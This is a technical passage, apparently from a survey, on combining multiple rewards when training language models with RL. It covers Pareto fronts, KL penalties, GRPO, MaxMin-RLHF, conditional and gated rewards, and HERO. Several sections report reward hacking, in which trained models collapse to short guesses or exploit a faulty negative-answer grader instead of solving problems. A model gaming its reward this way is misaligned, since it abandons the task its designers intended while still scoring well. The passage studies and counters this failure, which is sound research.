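The set of achievable average scores can still be convex when the scores are non-convex functions of the model's parameters. Suppose a model has a single parameter $\theta$ and writes A, which scores $(1, 0)$, with probability $\sigma(\theta)$, and otherwise writes B, which scores $(0, 1)$. Its average scores, $\sigma(\theta)$ and $1-\sigma(\theta)$, are both curved functions of $\theta$, but plotting one against the other gives a straight line from B to A.

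Tasks with many steps need a longer proof, because an action also changes which situations the agent meets later. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023) prove in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that the set of reachable averages in such tasks is convex. Researchers had believed for more than a decade that its shape was irregular. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards, and a discount factor below 1, which makes later rewards count for less. It also assumes that the agent may use any policy that picks actions at random with probabilities that depend only on the current state.

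The proof starts with a policy that is not optimal for any weights, positive or negative. Lu, Herman and Yu show that small changes to such a policy can move its averages in any direction. It follows that some policy achieves every point on the straight line between the averages of two such policies, and taking limits extends this to the edge of the set of achievable averages. They then show that every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum with non-negative weights.

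The short argument above is enough when a language model receives one score at the end of each response. If responses have a maximum length, a model that can choose any probability for each next token can produce any distribution over responses.

### Where fixed weights still fall short

Average scores don't show what each user receives. An even mixture of A and B gives half of users a response they like but whose quality is zero, and the other half a good response they dislike. A designer who needs every response to be acceptable on both scores should prefer C. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Distributional Pareto-Optimal Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, define Pareto optimality for the whole distribution of returns instead of its average, and give autonomous driving as a case where the distribution matters.

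To favour C, the designer can combine each response's two scores nonlinearly before training averages them across responses. If the reward is the lower of the two scores, A and B get 0 and C gets 0.4, so GRPO reinforces C. Conditional rewards, which grant one reward only if another is high enough, also combine the scores nonlinearly. Taking the lower of the two average scores instead favours the mixture of A and B, which gets 0.5 while C gets 0.4.

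The non-convexity argument also applies to selecting training data, where the candidates are single responses. *ParetoHqD* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) selects responses for supervised fine-tuning, and points out that only the endpoints of a concave front get the top weighted score. Its method draws a line from the best possible pair of scores through a compromise point that depends on the weights, and picks the responses on or near the front closest to this line. With equal weights and scores from 0 to 1, the line is the diagonal, so the method would pick C first from the example.

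Ties are a problem even for averages. At equal weights, A, B and every mixture of them have the same weighted sum. At weights of 0.51 and 0.49, the best policy always writes A. Changing the weights can therefore switch the best policy between always writing A and always writing B, but no weights select a particular mixture. Lu, Herman and Yu also found that nearly all weights lead to policies that never randomise, and that at the few weights where mixtures are optimal, the algorithm returns an arbitrary one.

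Ordinary GRPO makes the switch especially abrupt because it scales small differences between totals up to full-size advantages. Weights of 0.51 and 0.49 therefore reinforce A over B as strongly as weights of 1 and 0 would. Real training uses many prompts, and if each one switches at a different weight, the averages can still change gradually during a sweep. This may explain the gradual trade-offs in the image and web-page sweeps.

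A restricted policy may not reach the whole convex set. A model that always writes its most likely response can't mix A and B on one prompt, so C is on the front again for that prompt, but no weights select it. Over many similar prompts, the model could still write A for half and B for the rest, if it can learn which response to give to each prompt.

Training may also stop short of the front. *Finite-Time Convergence and Sample Complexity of Actor-Critic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that practical problems are typically non-convex, which makes finding Pareto-optimal solutions NP-hard in general. No known method solves every such problem efficiently, so algorithms commonly find Pareto-stationary points instead, where no small step improves every objective. If some training runs stop short of the front, the measured front can have dents that the true front lacks. Changing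 the weights during training, as Lu, Wang and colleagues recommend, might then move the model past a bad stopping point.

Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, provide some evidence that weighted sums miss trade-offs in large part because of how they are optimised. They repeat the claim that weighted sums reach only the convex parts of the front, but their method keeps linear weights and still finds broader fronts than earlier methods on simulated control tasks. It applies PPO's clipping to each objective separately, then weights the results. In their tests, the gradients of different objectives pointed against each other in 36% to 53% of training steps.

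The method also adds a term that makes the policy behave differently under different weights, so late weighting may not be the only cause of the gains. With GRPO and a single update per batch, clipping has no effect, and late weighting would amount to per-reward normalisation.

### What a KL penalty does to the mixture

In standard RLHF, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$. Vojnovic and Yun use this formula as their baseline.

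If the reference model writes A, B and C equally often and the penalty is $\beta = 0.2$, weights of 0.5 and 0.5 give rewards $r$ of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4. The values of $\exp(r/\beta)$ are then 12.2, 12.2 and 7.4, so the best policy writes A and B about 38% of the time each and C about 23%. The next table shows what happens as the preference weight rises and the quality weight falls by the same amount.

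| Preference weight | A | B | C | Average preference | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38% | 38% | 23% | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 0.6 | 58% | 21% | 21% | 0.66 | 0.30 |
| 0.7 | 74% | 10% | 16% | 0.80 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 91% | 2% | 7% | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| 1.0 | 95% | 1% | 5% | 0.97 | 0.03 |

Each weight now has exactly one best policy, and a small change in the weight changes the policy only slightly. The best policy writes C some of the time at every weight, but C is never the most likely response. If the reference model instead wrote C 80% of the time and A and B 10% each, the best policy at equal weights would write C 71% of the time. The penalty therefore preserves a balanced response mainly when the reference model already tends to write it.

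Lu, Herman and Yu get the same smoothing by adding an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness and is equivalent to a KL penalty with a uniform reference. They prove that the best averages then change continuously with the weights. In their experiments on four simulated robots, an algorithm with the bonus earned more reward than earlier weighted-sum methods. On one robot, the largest bonus they tried lowered the final reward because it pulled the policy too far from the original task.

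*SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) applies this to KL-regularised training and shows that, under its conditions, sweeping the weights reaches the entire front of scores after subtracting the KL penalty. Because of the penalty, this front lies inside the front of the raw averages. The paper also points out that evenly spaced weights produce unevenly spaced outcomes. In the table, raising the preference weight from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the average preference score by 0.18, about seven times as much as raising it from 0.9 to 1.0. The paper's algorithm estimates the distances between neighbouring outcomes and chooses new weights to even them out.

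### GRPO settles on a different policy

The formula for standard RLHF does not describe ordinary GRPO. Vojnovic and Yun derive the policies that GRPO would leave unchanged if training continued, ignoring clipping. For large groups, every response that the policy still writes must satisfy

$$\pi(y)\left(1 - \frac{R(y)-\bar R}{\beta s}\right) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$$

where $\bar R$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the total reward over the policy's own responses. The division by $s$ makes the effective penalty $\beta s$, which shrinks as the policy concentrates on responses with similar rewards. The gradient of GRPO's penalty also matches that of the reverse KL divergence, which averages over the reference model's responses instead of the trained model's. This is why the exponential disappears.

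For the three responses, with equal weights, $\beta = 0.2$ and a uniform reference, these conditions give C the following shares. The first and last rows change C's two scores.

| C's scores | Standard RLHF | GRPO, groups of two | GRPO, large groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.1) | 6.3% | 5.8% | 0.4% |
| (0.4, 0.4) | 23.3% | 5.8% | 0.4% |
| (0.49, 0.49) | 32.2% | 5.8% | 0.4% |

Under GRPO, C becomes equally rare whether its total is slightly or far below the others. A and B have equal totals here, so the only difference between totals is the gap to C, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of that gap.

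Under GRPO, the penalty also fails to smooth the switch between A and B. Suppose a prompt has only these two responses, the reference model produces each half the time, and the weights are 0.51 on preference and 0.49 on quality. Standard RLHF with $\beta = 0.2$ produces A 52% of the time. For GRPO with large groups, Vojnovic and Yun's solution for questions with two answers gives 99%, as it would for any preference weight above one half. Dr. GRPO also gives 52%, and per-reward normalisation without the batch step gives about 55%.

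A designer who wants the model to change gradually as the weight changes therefore has a reason to use one of these variants or to rely on variation between prompts. The figures describe where training would end, but real runs usually stop earlier. The figures also assume a much larger penalty than DeepSeek's 0.04 and 0.001, and a smaller penalty makes the switch even sharper.

### Compensation and strict priority

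A weighted sum lets a large enough gain in one reward make up for any loss in another, at a fixed rate. If an answer check returns 0 or 1, a wrong answer loses $w_O$ points, which a preference score $w_O/w_P$ higher would offset. With $w_O = 1$ and $w_P = 0.2$, five extra preference points make up for a factual failure. This may be acceptable when the flaw is slight awkwardness in a poem, but probably not when it is an error in the dose of a medicine.

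The alternative is strict priority, where a correct answer always ranks above a wrong one and the preference score only decides between equally correct answers. For a 0/1 correctness check, fixed weights achieve this if $w_O$ exceeds $w_P$ times the largest possible gap between preference scores, so the preference scores must have a known range.

Graded objective rewards make strict priority harder. Suppose the objective reward is the share of unit tests that a program passes, and preference scores differ by at most 5 points. For a program that passes 100% of tests to always rank above one that passes 99%, $w_O$ must be more than 500 times $w_P$. With 1,000 tests, the ratio must exceed 5,000 for one more passed test to always outweigh the difference in preference scores. If the objective reward can differ by arbitrarily small amounts, no finite ratio is large enough.

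Few designers would want such a rule for a graded metric anyway, because a difference of 0.0001 in BLEURT would override any difference in preference. A threshold is usually closer to what they want.

Weights that rank every correct response above every wrong one can still let the model trade accuracy for style on average. Suppose correctness has a weight of 10 and a preference score between 0 and 5 has a weight of 1, so that no wrong answer can outrank a correct one. If the model can't improve its style without losing some accuracy elsewhere, losing one percentage point of accuracy lowers the average total reward by 0.1. Raising the average preference score by 0.2 adds 0.2, so the total still rises by 0.1.

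### Averaging over users is also a weighted sum

The preference score itself usually combines the tastes of many people. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, show what happens when a designer fits a single reward model to comparisons from several groups of users. If group $u$ supplies a share $\eta_u$ of the data and prefers response $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $p_u$, the model learns the probability

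$$p(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sum_u \eta_u\, p_u(y_1 \succ y_2)$$

The weights in this sum are the groups' shares of the data, so whoever recruited the annotators effectively chose them.

The model averages probabilities rather than scores. Suppose 80% of comparisons come from people who choose a long answer over a short one 70% of the time, and 20% come from people who choose it 10% of the time. The learned probability is 58%, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.32 in favour of the long answer. The weighted average of the two groups' own gaps, 0.85 and −2.20, is 0.24. The smaller group's strong dislike therefore counts for less than it would if the scores were averaged.

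Chakraborty and colleagues tested this with two groups of users simulated by GPT-4. When the groups were the same size, a single reward model predicted their choices with 67% and 70% accuracy. When one group was ten times as large as the other, accuracy was 72% for the majority and 42% for the minority, which is worse than guessing.

Their alternative, MaxMin-RLHF, first sorts users into groups. It assigns each user to the reward model that best explains that user's choices, refits the models, and repeats. It then trains the policy with PPO, and at each step raises the reward of whichever group currently has the lowest average. The aim is to maximise

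$$\min_u\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_u(y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The next table gives win rates against the untrained 7-billion-parameter model for three pairs of simulated groups, as judged by GPT-4. The second group in each pair is the minority in the 10:1 data.

| Pair | MaxMin-RLHF | Single reward, 1:1 data | Single reward, 10:1 data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.5%, 60.0% | 56.0%, 52.0% | 55.1%, 45.1% |
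| 2 | 54.5%, 56.0% | 53.7%, 54.0% | 54.0%, 46.0% |
| 3 | 57.8%, 55.6% | 55.9%, 52.6% | 56.0%, 45.0% |

MaxMin-RLHF's reward models were learned from users split evenly between the two groups, so the 1:1 column is the fairer comparison. In that column, MaxMin-RLHF leads by 2 to 8 points for the second group and 1 to 2 points for the first. The direction is consistent, but the size of the lead is uncertain because the test used only 50 prompts, which gives each win rate a margin of error of about 14 points.

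*The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that maximising the lowest reward gives the same value as maximising a weighted sum at one particular set of weights, the set that makes the maximum weighted sum as small as possible. For A, B and C without a penalty, the maximum weighted sum is the largest of $w_P$, $1-w_P$ and 0.4, which is smallest at $w_P = 0.5$. All mixtures of A and B tie at this weight, so the weight alone does not identify the even mixture. The max-min rule selects the even mixture because any other leaves one average below 0.5.

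The max-min rule also depends on reward levels, which GRPO removes. The rule compares these levels across groups to find the worst-off group, so the arbitrary constant in Bradley-Terry scores can decide which group counts as worst off. Before using the rule on several reward models, or on a preference reward and an objective reward, a designer has to decide which scores count as equally good.

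## When an easy reward displaces a hard one, and conditional rewards as a remedy

A weighted sum counts each reward separately, so a model can collect an easy reward without attempting a hard one. For example, keeping a response under 4,000 tokens is easier than solving a competition problem, and writing a charming answer is often easier than writing a correct one. If the two rewards compete, training usually raises the easy one first, and the hard one may never recover. A conditional reward removes this shortcut by giving the easy reward only to responses that also earn the hard one.

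### Why the easy reward comes first

Suppose 80% of a model's responses earn nothing, 10% are short guesses that always earn a brevity reward, and 10% are careful solutions that earn a correctness reward half the time. No response earns both, and the two rewards are worth the same. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li and colleagues work out what an average GRPO step does in such a case. The logit of response type $j$, the number from which the policy computes that type's probability, changes in proportion to

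$$\pi_j(\mu_j - s)$$

where $\pi_j$ is the type's share of all responses, $\mu_j$ is its chance of earning a reward, and $s$ is the average chance over all responses.

Here $s$ is 0.15. Guesses get 0.1 × 0.85 = 0.085 and careful solutions get 0.1 × 0.35 = 0.035, so training encourages both, but guesses more than twice as strongly. Later, when guesses make up 60% of responses and careful solutions are still 10%, $s$ is 0.65. A careful solution, with its 50% chance of earning the reward, is now below average, so training discourages it. Its reward and weight have not changed, but the additional guesses have raised the average that GRPO compares it with.

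The smallest model in *GDPO*'s mathematics runs likewise learned the length reward first, at the expense of correctness. Correctness then recovered under both ordinary GRPO and GDPO. After about 400 steps, it began to fall again under GRPO and the longest responses in each batch grew sharply, while correctness kept improving under GDPO.

### Lowering the weight of the easy reward

One remedy is to give the easy reward a smaller weight. *GDPO* tested this on DeepSeek-R1-7B, keeping the weight on correctness at 1 and lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.25. It then repeated the sweep with a conditional length reward, which a response earned only if it was correct and within the length limit. Each cell gives the accuracy on AIME 2024 and the share of responses over the length limit.

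| Length weight | Ordinary length reward: GRPO | GDPO | Conditional length reward: GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50.2%, 2.1% | 53.1%, 0.2% | 53.3%, 29.2% | 57.7%, 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 51.2%, 2.5% | 54.4%, 1.5% | 55.5%, 38.3% | 56.0%, 31.9% |
| 0.5 | 52.1%, 2.3% | 53.8%, 0.8% | 56.5%, 43.8% | 57.7%, 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 53.3%, 4.9% | 54.7%, 3.9% | 56.8%, 51.2% | 57.7%, 32.8% |

With the ordinary length reward, halving the weight barely changed how often the model exceeded the limit. The share of overlong responses clearly rose only at a weight of 0.25, and even then it stayed below 5%. Accuracy under GRPO improved by about a point with each reduction in weight, but three points on AIME amount to roughly one problem. All eight runs ended below the 55.4% that the model scored before training.

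GRPO was insensitive to the length weight partly because the weight cancels in groups where every answer is wrong. GDPO avoids most of that cancellation but was also insensitive, so something else must contribute. A 0/1 length reward keeps training the model towards compliance until nearly every response complies, and a smaller weight may only delay this.

### Paying for length only when the answer is correct

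The general form of a conditional reward in *GDPO* is

$$\tilde E_i = \begin{cases} E_i & \text{if } M_i \ge t\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $M_i$ is the main reward of response $i$, $E_i$ is the easy one, and $t$ is a threshold. For a 0/1 answer check, the condition is simply that the answer is correct. A graded main reward needs a choice of threshold. *GDPO*'s coding runs paid the length reward only to programs that passed every test, so a program that failed one test in a hundred got nothing for being short.

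With the conditional reward, the model no longer shortened its responses so quickly, and its correctness dipped only slightly at the start. At a length weight of 1, GDPO reached 57.7% on AIME and GRPO reached 53.3%. At 0.25 the gap was under one percentage point, which means much of GDPO's lead came from testing GRPO at a weight that didn't suit it. Conditioning left GRPO's average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks at 68.3% with a weight of 1, but raised it from 68.8% to 70.6% with a weight of 0.25. It also raised GDPO's average at 0.25 from 69.3% to 71.2%.

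The conditional reward improved accuracy, but more responses exceeded the length limit. On AIME, 12% to 51% did so, compared with at most 5% before. A wrong answer now receives the same reward whether it is short or long, so training does little to encourage brevity on problems the model rarely solves. A designer who needs a firm length limit might reasonably prefer the ordinary reward.

*GDPO* concludes that the weight's effect becomes more predictable once the reward is conditional. The AIME results for GRPO fit this conclusion, as the share of overlong responses rose steadily from 29.2% to 51.2% as the weight fell. But under GDPO itself, the share jumped from 12.3% to 31.9% at the first reduction in weight and then hardly changed. On MATH, an easier benchmark, the share rose steadily under both methods.

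### A model in which the easy reward always wins

Li and colleagues prove that, in a simple setting, treating the two rewards equally always ends with the easy one displacing the hard one. The setting is the three-action policy from their weight calculations, with rewards of 0 or 1, except that one response can now earn both rewards. The chance of this is the *compatibility* $\eta$, and $\rho$ measures how reliably the main action succeeds otherwise.

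| Action | Both rewards | Easy reward only | Main reward only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | $\eta$ | $1-\eta$ | 0 | 0 |
| Main | $\eta$ | 0 | $(1-\eta)\rho$ | $(1-\eta)(1-\rho)$ |
| Null | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The theorem applies to *symmetric* rules for combining the rewards, meaning rules that give the same total when the two rewards are swapped. The rule must also give a higher total for one reward than for none, and never a lower total for both than for one. If $\eta$ and $\rho$ are below 1, GRPO's average update drives the probability of the easy action to 1 from any starting policy, even one that strongly favours the main action.

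With a plain sum of the rewards, the easy action's expected total exceeds the main action's by $(1-\eta)(1-\rho)$. With $\rho = 0.9$ and $\eta = 0.1$, the expected totals are 1.10 and 1.01. In a numerical run that started with a 45% probability on the main action and 5% on the easy one, the main action's probability first rose and then fell. After about 10,000 updates, the policy chose the easy action 99% of the time.

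The problem in the proof comes from treating the two rewards as equally valuable when they aren't, and is not specific to GRPO. The easy action has the higher expected sum, so any method that maximises the sum should choose it, and Li and colleagues show that exact policy-gradient training does so. If the designer's true values are 0.9 for the main reward and 0.1 for the easy one, the main action is worth 0.83 and the easy action 0.19. In general, the outcome is bad for the designer if $\rho$ times the true value of the main reward exceeds the true value of the easy one.

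The theorem makes strong simplifying assumptions. It considers a single prompt and a policy that can adjust the probability of each action freely, with no clipping or KL penalty. It also replaces the random update from a sampled group with the average update. The result describes the end of training, which may take very long to reach. With $\rho = 0.5$ and $\eta = 0.8$, one run needed about a million updates, whereas the language models in the same paper trained for 500 steps.

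The theorem does not cover unequal weights or MO-GRPO. In numerical runs with groups of eight and $\rho = 0.9$, MO-GRPO could retain the main action if $\eta$ was above 0.18 and the policy already favoured that action. Below 0.18, it too drifted to the easy action.

### Brevity and negative answers

Li and colleagues then trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on hard mathematics problems. They used groups of eight responses, each limited to 512 tokens, and no KL penalty. The main reward was for a correct final answer. In one test, the easy reward went to any response under 200 tokens. In the other, it went to any response with a negative final answer, to imitate a faulty grader. Only about 5% of the problems have a negative solution.

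The table shows pass@4, the share of held-out problems that a model solves at least once in four attempts. Li and colleagues propose the gated rule, which gives the easy reward only for correct answers.

| Training reward | Brevity, 1.7B | Brevity, 4B | Negative answers, 1.7B | Negative answers, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.140 | 0.076 | 0.140 | 0.076 |
| Correctness alone | 0.481 | 0.634 | 0.481 | 0.634 |
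| Plain sum | 0.138 | 0.220 | 0.026 | 0.041 |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.202 | 0.213 | 0.040 | 0.616 |
| Plain sum, Dr. GRPO | 0.174 | 0.212 | 0.036 | 0.039 |
| MO-GRPO | 0.151 | 0.217 | 0.033 | 0.021 |
| Minimum of the two | 0.142 | 0.219 | 0.387 | 0.051 |
| Gated rule | 0.453 | 0.581 | 0.494 | 0.632 |

With the plain sum and a brevity reward, the smaller model learned to write just nine tokens, the answer template with a guessed number in it. MO-GRPO led to the same behaviour. When trained on correctness alone, the smaller model averaged 328 tokens. The gated rule cut this to 220 and lowered pass@4 by about three points. On the 4-billion-parameter model, the gated rule cut the length from 310 to 175 tokens and lowered pass@4 by about five points.

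The untrained models' scores are a poor baseline. Their responses averaged 479 and 497 tokens under a limit of 512, so many were probably cut off. Correctness training may have partly taught the models to finish within the limit. This doesn't affect the comparison between the trained models.

In the negative-answer test, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 worked on the larger model, where only 4.1% of final answers were negative, but failed completely on the smaller one. Model size is a plausible reason for the difference. After training on correctness alone, the larger model solved 50% of problems in a single attempt and the smaller one 31%. A stronger model produces fewer groups without a correct answer, which are the groups where GRPO cancels the small weight. But the same weights failed on the larger model when the easy reward was for brevity, so a weight that is safe with one easy reward can be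 unsafe with another.

A KL penalty didn't solve the problem either. With the plain sum and $\beta = 0.01$, both models still collapsed in both tests. With $\beta = 1$, the smaller model's single-attempt accuracy rose only from 0.068 to about 0.073. Li and colleagues tested no values in between, where a useful penalty would most likely be.

The same pattern appeared when the models wrote programs and the easy reward was for running in under 60 milliseconds. The plain sum lowered the larger model's pass@4 from 0.593 to 0.350. The gated rule kept pass@4 at 0.595 and reduced the average running time from 486 to 434 milliseconds.

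When Li and colleagues rewarded responses under 128 tokens, the plain sum affected two Llama models differently. Llama-3.2-3B collapsed to bare answers of six to eight tokens, with single-attempt accuracy between 0.26 and 0.29. Llama-3.1-8B learned to reason within the limit and kept its accuracy between 0.55 and 0.62. The gated rule reached 0.657 on the smaller model and 0.627 on the larger one, while training on correctness alone reached 0.766 on both. On the larger model, gating therefore gained little over the plain sum and scored 14 points lower than training on correctness alone. In the negative-answer test, however, the plain sum lowered the same model's accuracy to 0.061, while gating kept it at 0.785.

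### The gated formula

Li and colleagues call their method Trust-Anchored Gating. With one main and one easy reward, the gated reward is

$$R_i = M_i\,\frac{1+\lambda E_i}{1+\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ is a positive number that sets how much the easy reward matters. A wrong answer gets 0 whether it is short or long. With $\lambda = 1$, which they used in their main experiments, a correct long answer gets 0.5 and a correct short one gets 1.

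GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the constant $1+\lambda$, so the formula gives the same advantages as $M_i + \lambda M_iE_i$. For 0/1 rewards, this is the correctness reward plus *GDPO*'s conditional reward weighted by $\lambda$. The two papers therefore tested the same reward, one at 512 tokens with small Qwen models and the other at much greater lengths.

Li and colleagues prove that gating reverses the outcome in the three-action model, so that the policy converges to the main action from any start and for any positive $\lambda$, if $\rho > 0$ and $\eta < 1$. The experimental results also depended fairly little on $\lambda$. As it varied from 0.25 to 4 in the brevity test, the smaller model's single-attempt accuracy stayed between 0.254 and 0.282, compared with 0.310 when correctness was the only reward.

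Even with gating, training can discourage a correct answer. Suppose six of eight responses are correct and short, one is correct and long, and one is wrong. With $\lambda = 1$ the average reward is 0.81, so the correct long answer, with a reward of 0.5, gets an advantage of −0.90. If some problems need a long solution, discouraging long correct answers can lower accuracy, which may explain some of the points that gating lost in the brevity tests.

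### Choosing which reward leads

A gate needs one reward to act as the condition. To choose it, Li and colleagues train a separate copy of the starting model on each reward alone for 300 steps, then measure how far each copy has moved. They use the reward whose copy moved least as the condition, then start joint training from the original model.

Movement here means the KL divergence of the trained copy from the starting model, averaged over the tokens the copy writes. The direction of the divergence matters because a shortcut is typically something the starting model almost never does. The shortcut appears in the trained copy's text and makes the divergence there large, but a divergence measured on the starting model's text can miss it. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the divergence on the copy's text was 4.18 after brevity training and 1.01 after correctness training. On the starting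 model's text, the order reversed, with 0.15 for brevity and 0.68 for correctness.

The procedure picked correctness in every experiment, but it measures how little a reward changes the model, not how much the reward matters. A reward that no response ever earns produces no updates, so its copy of the model would not change and the procedure would choose that reward. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a small change does not guarantee agreement with the designer's true aim. A designer who combines an answer check with a preference model usually already knows which should take priority, and can skip the trial runs.

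### What gating leaves open

The easy rewards in these experiments were exact 0/1 tests involving a token limit, a running time and a minus sign. Li and colleagues chose these tests because they knew in advance whether a correct response could pass them. A preference score, by contrast, is graded and noisy, and often partly tracks correctness. The experiments are good evidence that a model will abandon a hard reward for an easy one, but they don't measure how often a preference model would cause this.

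Gating also gives no signal on prompts where no response in the group earns the main reward, because every response gets 0 and every advantage is therefore zero, as happens when correctness is the only reward. On prompts where every answer is correct, $\lambda$ cancels as an ordinary weight does, but there the advantages only rank correct answers against each other.

### HERO: a band of scores for each verdict

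One way to learn from groups without a correct answer is to grade the wrong answers too, but keep their grades below those of correct ones. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, do this with a method called HERO. A rule-based checker first sorts the responses into correct and wrong. Within each class, HERO rescales the scores of a learned reward model so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. With $q_i$ as the rescaled score, the reward is

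$$R_i = \begin{cases} 1-\beta_c+2\beta_c\, q_i & \text{if the checker accepts the answer}\\ -\alpha_w+2\alpha_w\, q_i & \text{if it does not}\end{cases}$$

The constants $\alpha_w$ and $\beta_c$ set the widths of the two bands. For problems with easily checked answers, both were 0.05, so wrong answers scored between −0.05 and 0.05 and correct ones between 0.95 and 1.05. For other training sets, both were 0.1.

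The reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, was trained to score solutions to mathematics problems with checkable answers. HERO therefore combined two estimates of correctness, neither of which measured human preference. Combining them makes sense because checkers reject many correct answers that are written in an unexpected form. On problems chosen because their answers are hard to check, Tao and colleagues found that three rule-based checkers accepted 10%, 39% and 68% of the correct answers. With a low threshold, the reward model accepted 92% of them, but about a third of all the answers it accepted were wrong.

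They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,000 problems, with eight responses per problem. The table gives average accuracy on four tests with easily checked answers and on two where GPT-4o compared each answer with the reference solution.

| Training problems | Easily checked tests: reward model only | Checker only | HERO | Hard-to-check tests: reward model only | Checker only | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
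| Easily checked | 56.4 | 58.3 | 62.0 | 54.6 | 57.1 | 66.3 |
| Hard to check | 55.1 | 47.4 | 56.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 56.5 |
| Mixed | 55.1 | 56.1 | 58.8 | 54.0 | 58.9 | 64.1 |

HERO did best in all six comparisons. It also did best on average with a weaker 8-billion-parameter model, beating the better of the two single rewards by 2.0 to 5.6 points. However, the two runs that used only the reward model, one trained on hard-to-check problems and the other on mixed problems, have identical scores on all four easily checked tests, which suggests a copying error.

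Tao and colleagues also tried fixed weighted sums of the checker and the reward model. With weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 on the checker, accuracy on the easily checked tests was 57.6, 58.7 and 55.9, all below HERO's 62.0. The shortfall may be due more to mismatched scales than to weighted sums themselves. Sensible cut-offs for a correct answer on the reward model's scale ranged from 1 to 7 points, while the checker's scores differ by at most 1. If the mixtures used raw scores, even a weight of 0.9 could have given the checker only about half the influence. A fairer comparison would standardise the reward model's scores first.

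### When the bands stop limiting the reward model

The narrow bands limit the reward model's influence only in groups that contain both correct and wrong answers. If the checker rejects all eight responses, their rewards lie between −0.05 and 0.05, and GRPO scales these small differences up to full-size advantages. The reward model alone then determines the advantages, and a narrower band would not change them. Tao and colleagues regard this as a benefit, since the checker alone would provide no signal. They also found that grading the wrong answers helped more than grading the correct ones.

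Their reasoning holds for a reward model that estimates correctness, because the best-scoring rejected answer may well be right. A preference model would instead reinforce the most likeable wrong answer, which gating avoids. Even AceMath was unsafe as the only reward. When Tao and colleagues trained this way on hard-to-check problems, the average score rose from below 5 to above 30 within 100 steps, while accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark fell from about 75% to below 20%.

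HERO also multiplies every reward in a group by a factor that grows with the spread of the reward model's scores, to emphasise difficult prompts. As written, this should have no effect, because ordinary GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which cancels any shared factor. Tao and colleagues nevertheless report that the factor raised accuracy from 60.8 to 62.0 on easily checked tests, and from 69.4 to 73.2 on a hard-to-check one. Their code may apply the factor after the division, or the gains may be due to chance.

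### The minimum and the log-sigmoid sum

Two other rules are meant to require both rewards without giving either priority. The *minimum rule* uses the lower of the two rewards. For 0/1 rewards, a response earns 1 only if it satisfies both, so short wrong answers earn nothing, but neither do long correct ones. In the three-action model, the easy and main actions then have the same expected reward, $\eta$, so the rule does not favour the main action.

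In Li and colleagues' brevity tests, models trained with the minimum rule collapsed to nine-token guesses, as they did with the plain sum. This is probably because the models could seldom solve a problem in under 200 tokens at first, so lucky guesses earned much of the reward. In the negative-answer test, the rule could give a reward only on the 5% of problems with a negative solution. The smaller model learned slowly and reached 0.387, while 76% of the larger model's answers became negative.

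The *log-sigmoid sum* is older. Li and colleagues attribute it to Wang and colleagues' 2024 paper *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, and test it in the form

$$R_i = \log\sigma\big(4(M_i-0.5)\big) + \log\sigma\big(4(E_i-0.5)\big)$$

Each term is close to zero for a high score and strongly negative for a low one, so a very high score on one reward can't make up for a very low score on the other. The rule loses this property with 0/1 rewards, because each term is then either −0.13 or −2.13 and every reward earned adds exactly 2. The total is a rescaled plain sum, so GRPO computes the same advantages as it would from the plain sum, and Li and colleagues' runs with the rule are in effect repeats of the plain-sum runs. On the two Qwen models, single-attempt accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between the two sets of runs, so the collapse was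 not limited to a single run.

### One group under every rule

The rules differ more when the second reward is graded. The next table applies them to the four answers from the first example, with an answer check as the main reward and preference scores of 0.2, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.3. The gate uses $\lambda = 1$, and each band is 0.05 wide. The values are GRPO advantages, except for per-reward normalisation, where they are the sums of the standardised rewards. The last column shows what would happen if all four answers were wrong but kept their preference scores.

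| Rule | A: correct, curt | B: correct, clear | C: wrong, charming | D: wrong, muddled | If all were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | +0.42 | +1.26 | −0.21 | −1.48 | Preference decides |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | +0.95 | +1.04 | −0.93 | −1.07 | Preference decides |
| Per-reward normalisation | −0.10 | +1.37 | +0.46 | −1.73 | Preference decides |
| Log-sigmoid sum | +0.38 | +1.36 | −0.36 | −1.37 | Preference decides |
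| HERO's bands | +0.90 | +1.09 | −0.90 | −1.09 | Preference decides |
| Minimum | 0.00 | +1.63 | −0.82 | −0.82 | No signal |
| Gate | +0.70 | +1.26 | −0.98 | −0.98 | No signal |

Only the gate reinforces both correct answers and keeps the wrong answers' preference scores from affecting the reward. Under the minimum rule, the curt correct answer has an advantage of zero because its reward of 0.2 happens to equal the group's average. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give almost the same advantages as the bands in this group, but the bands would keep the correct answers ahead even if C's preference score were 20.

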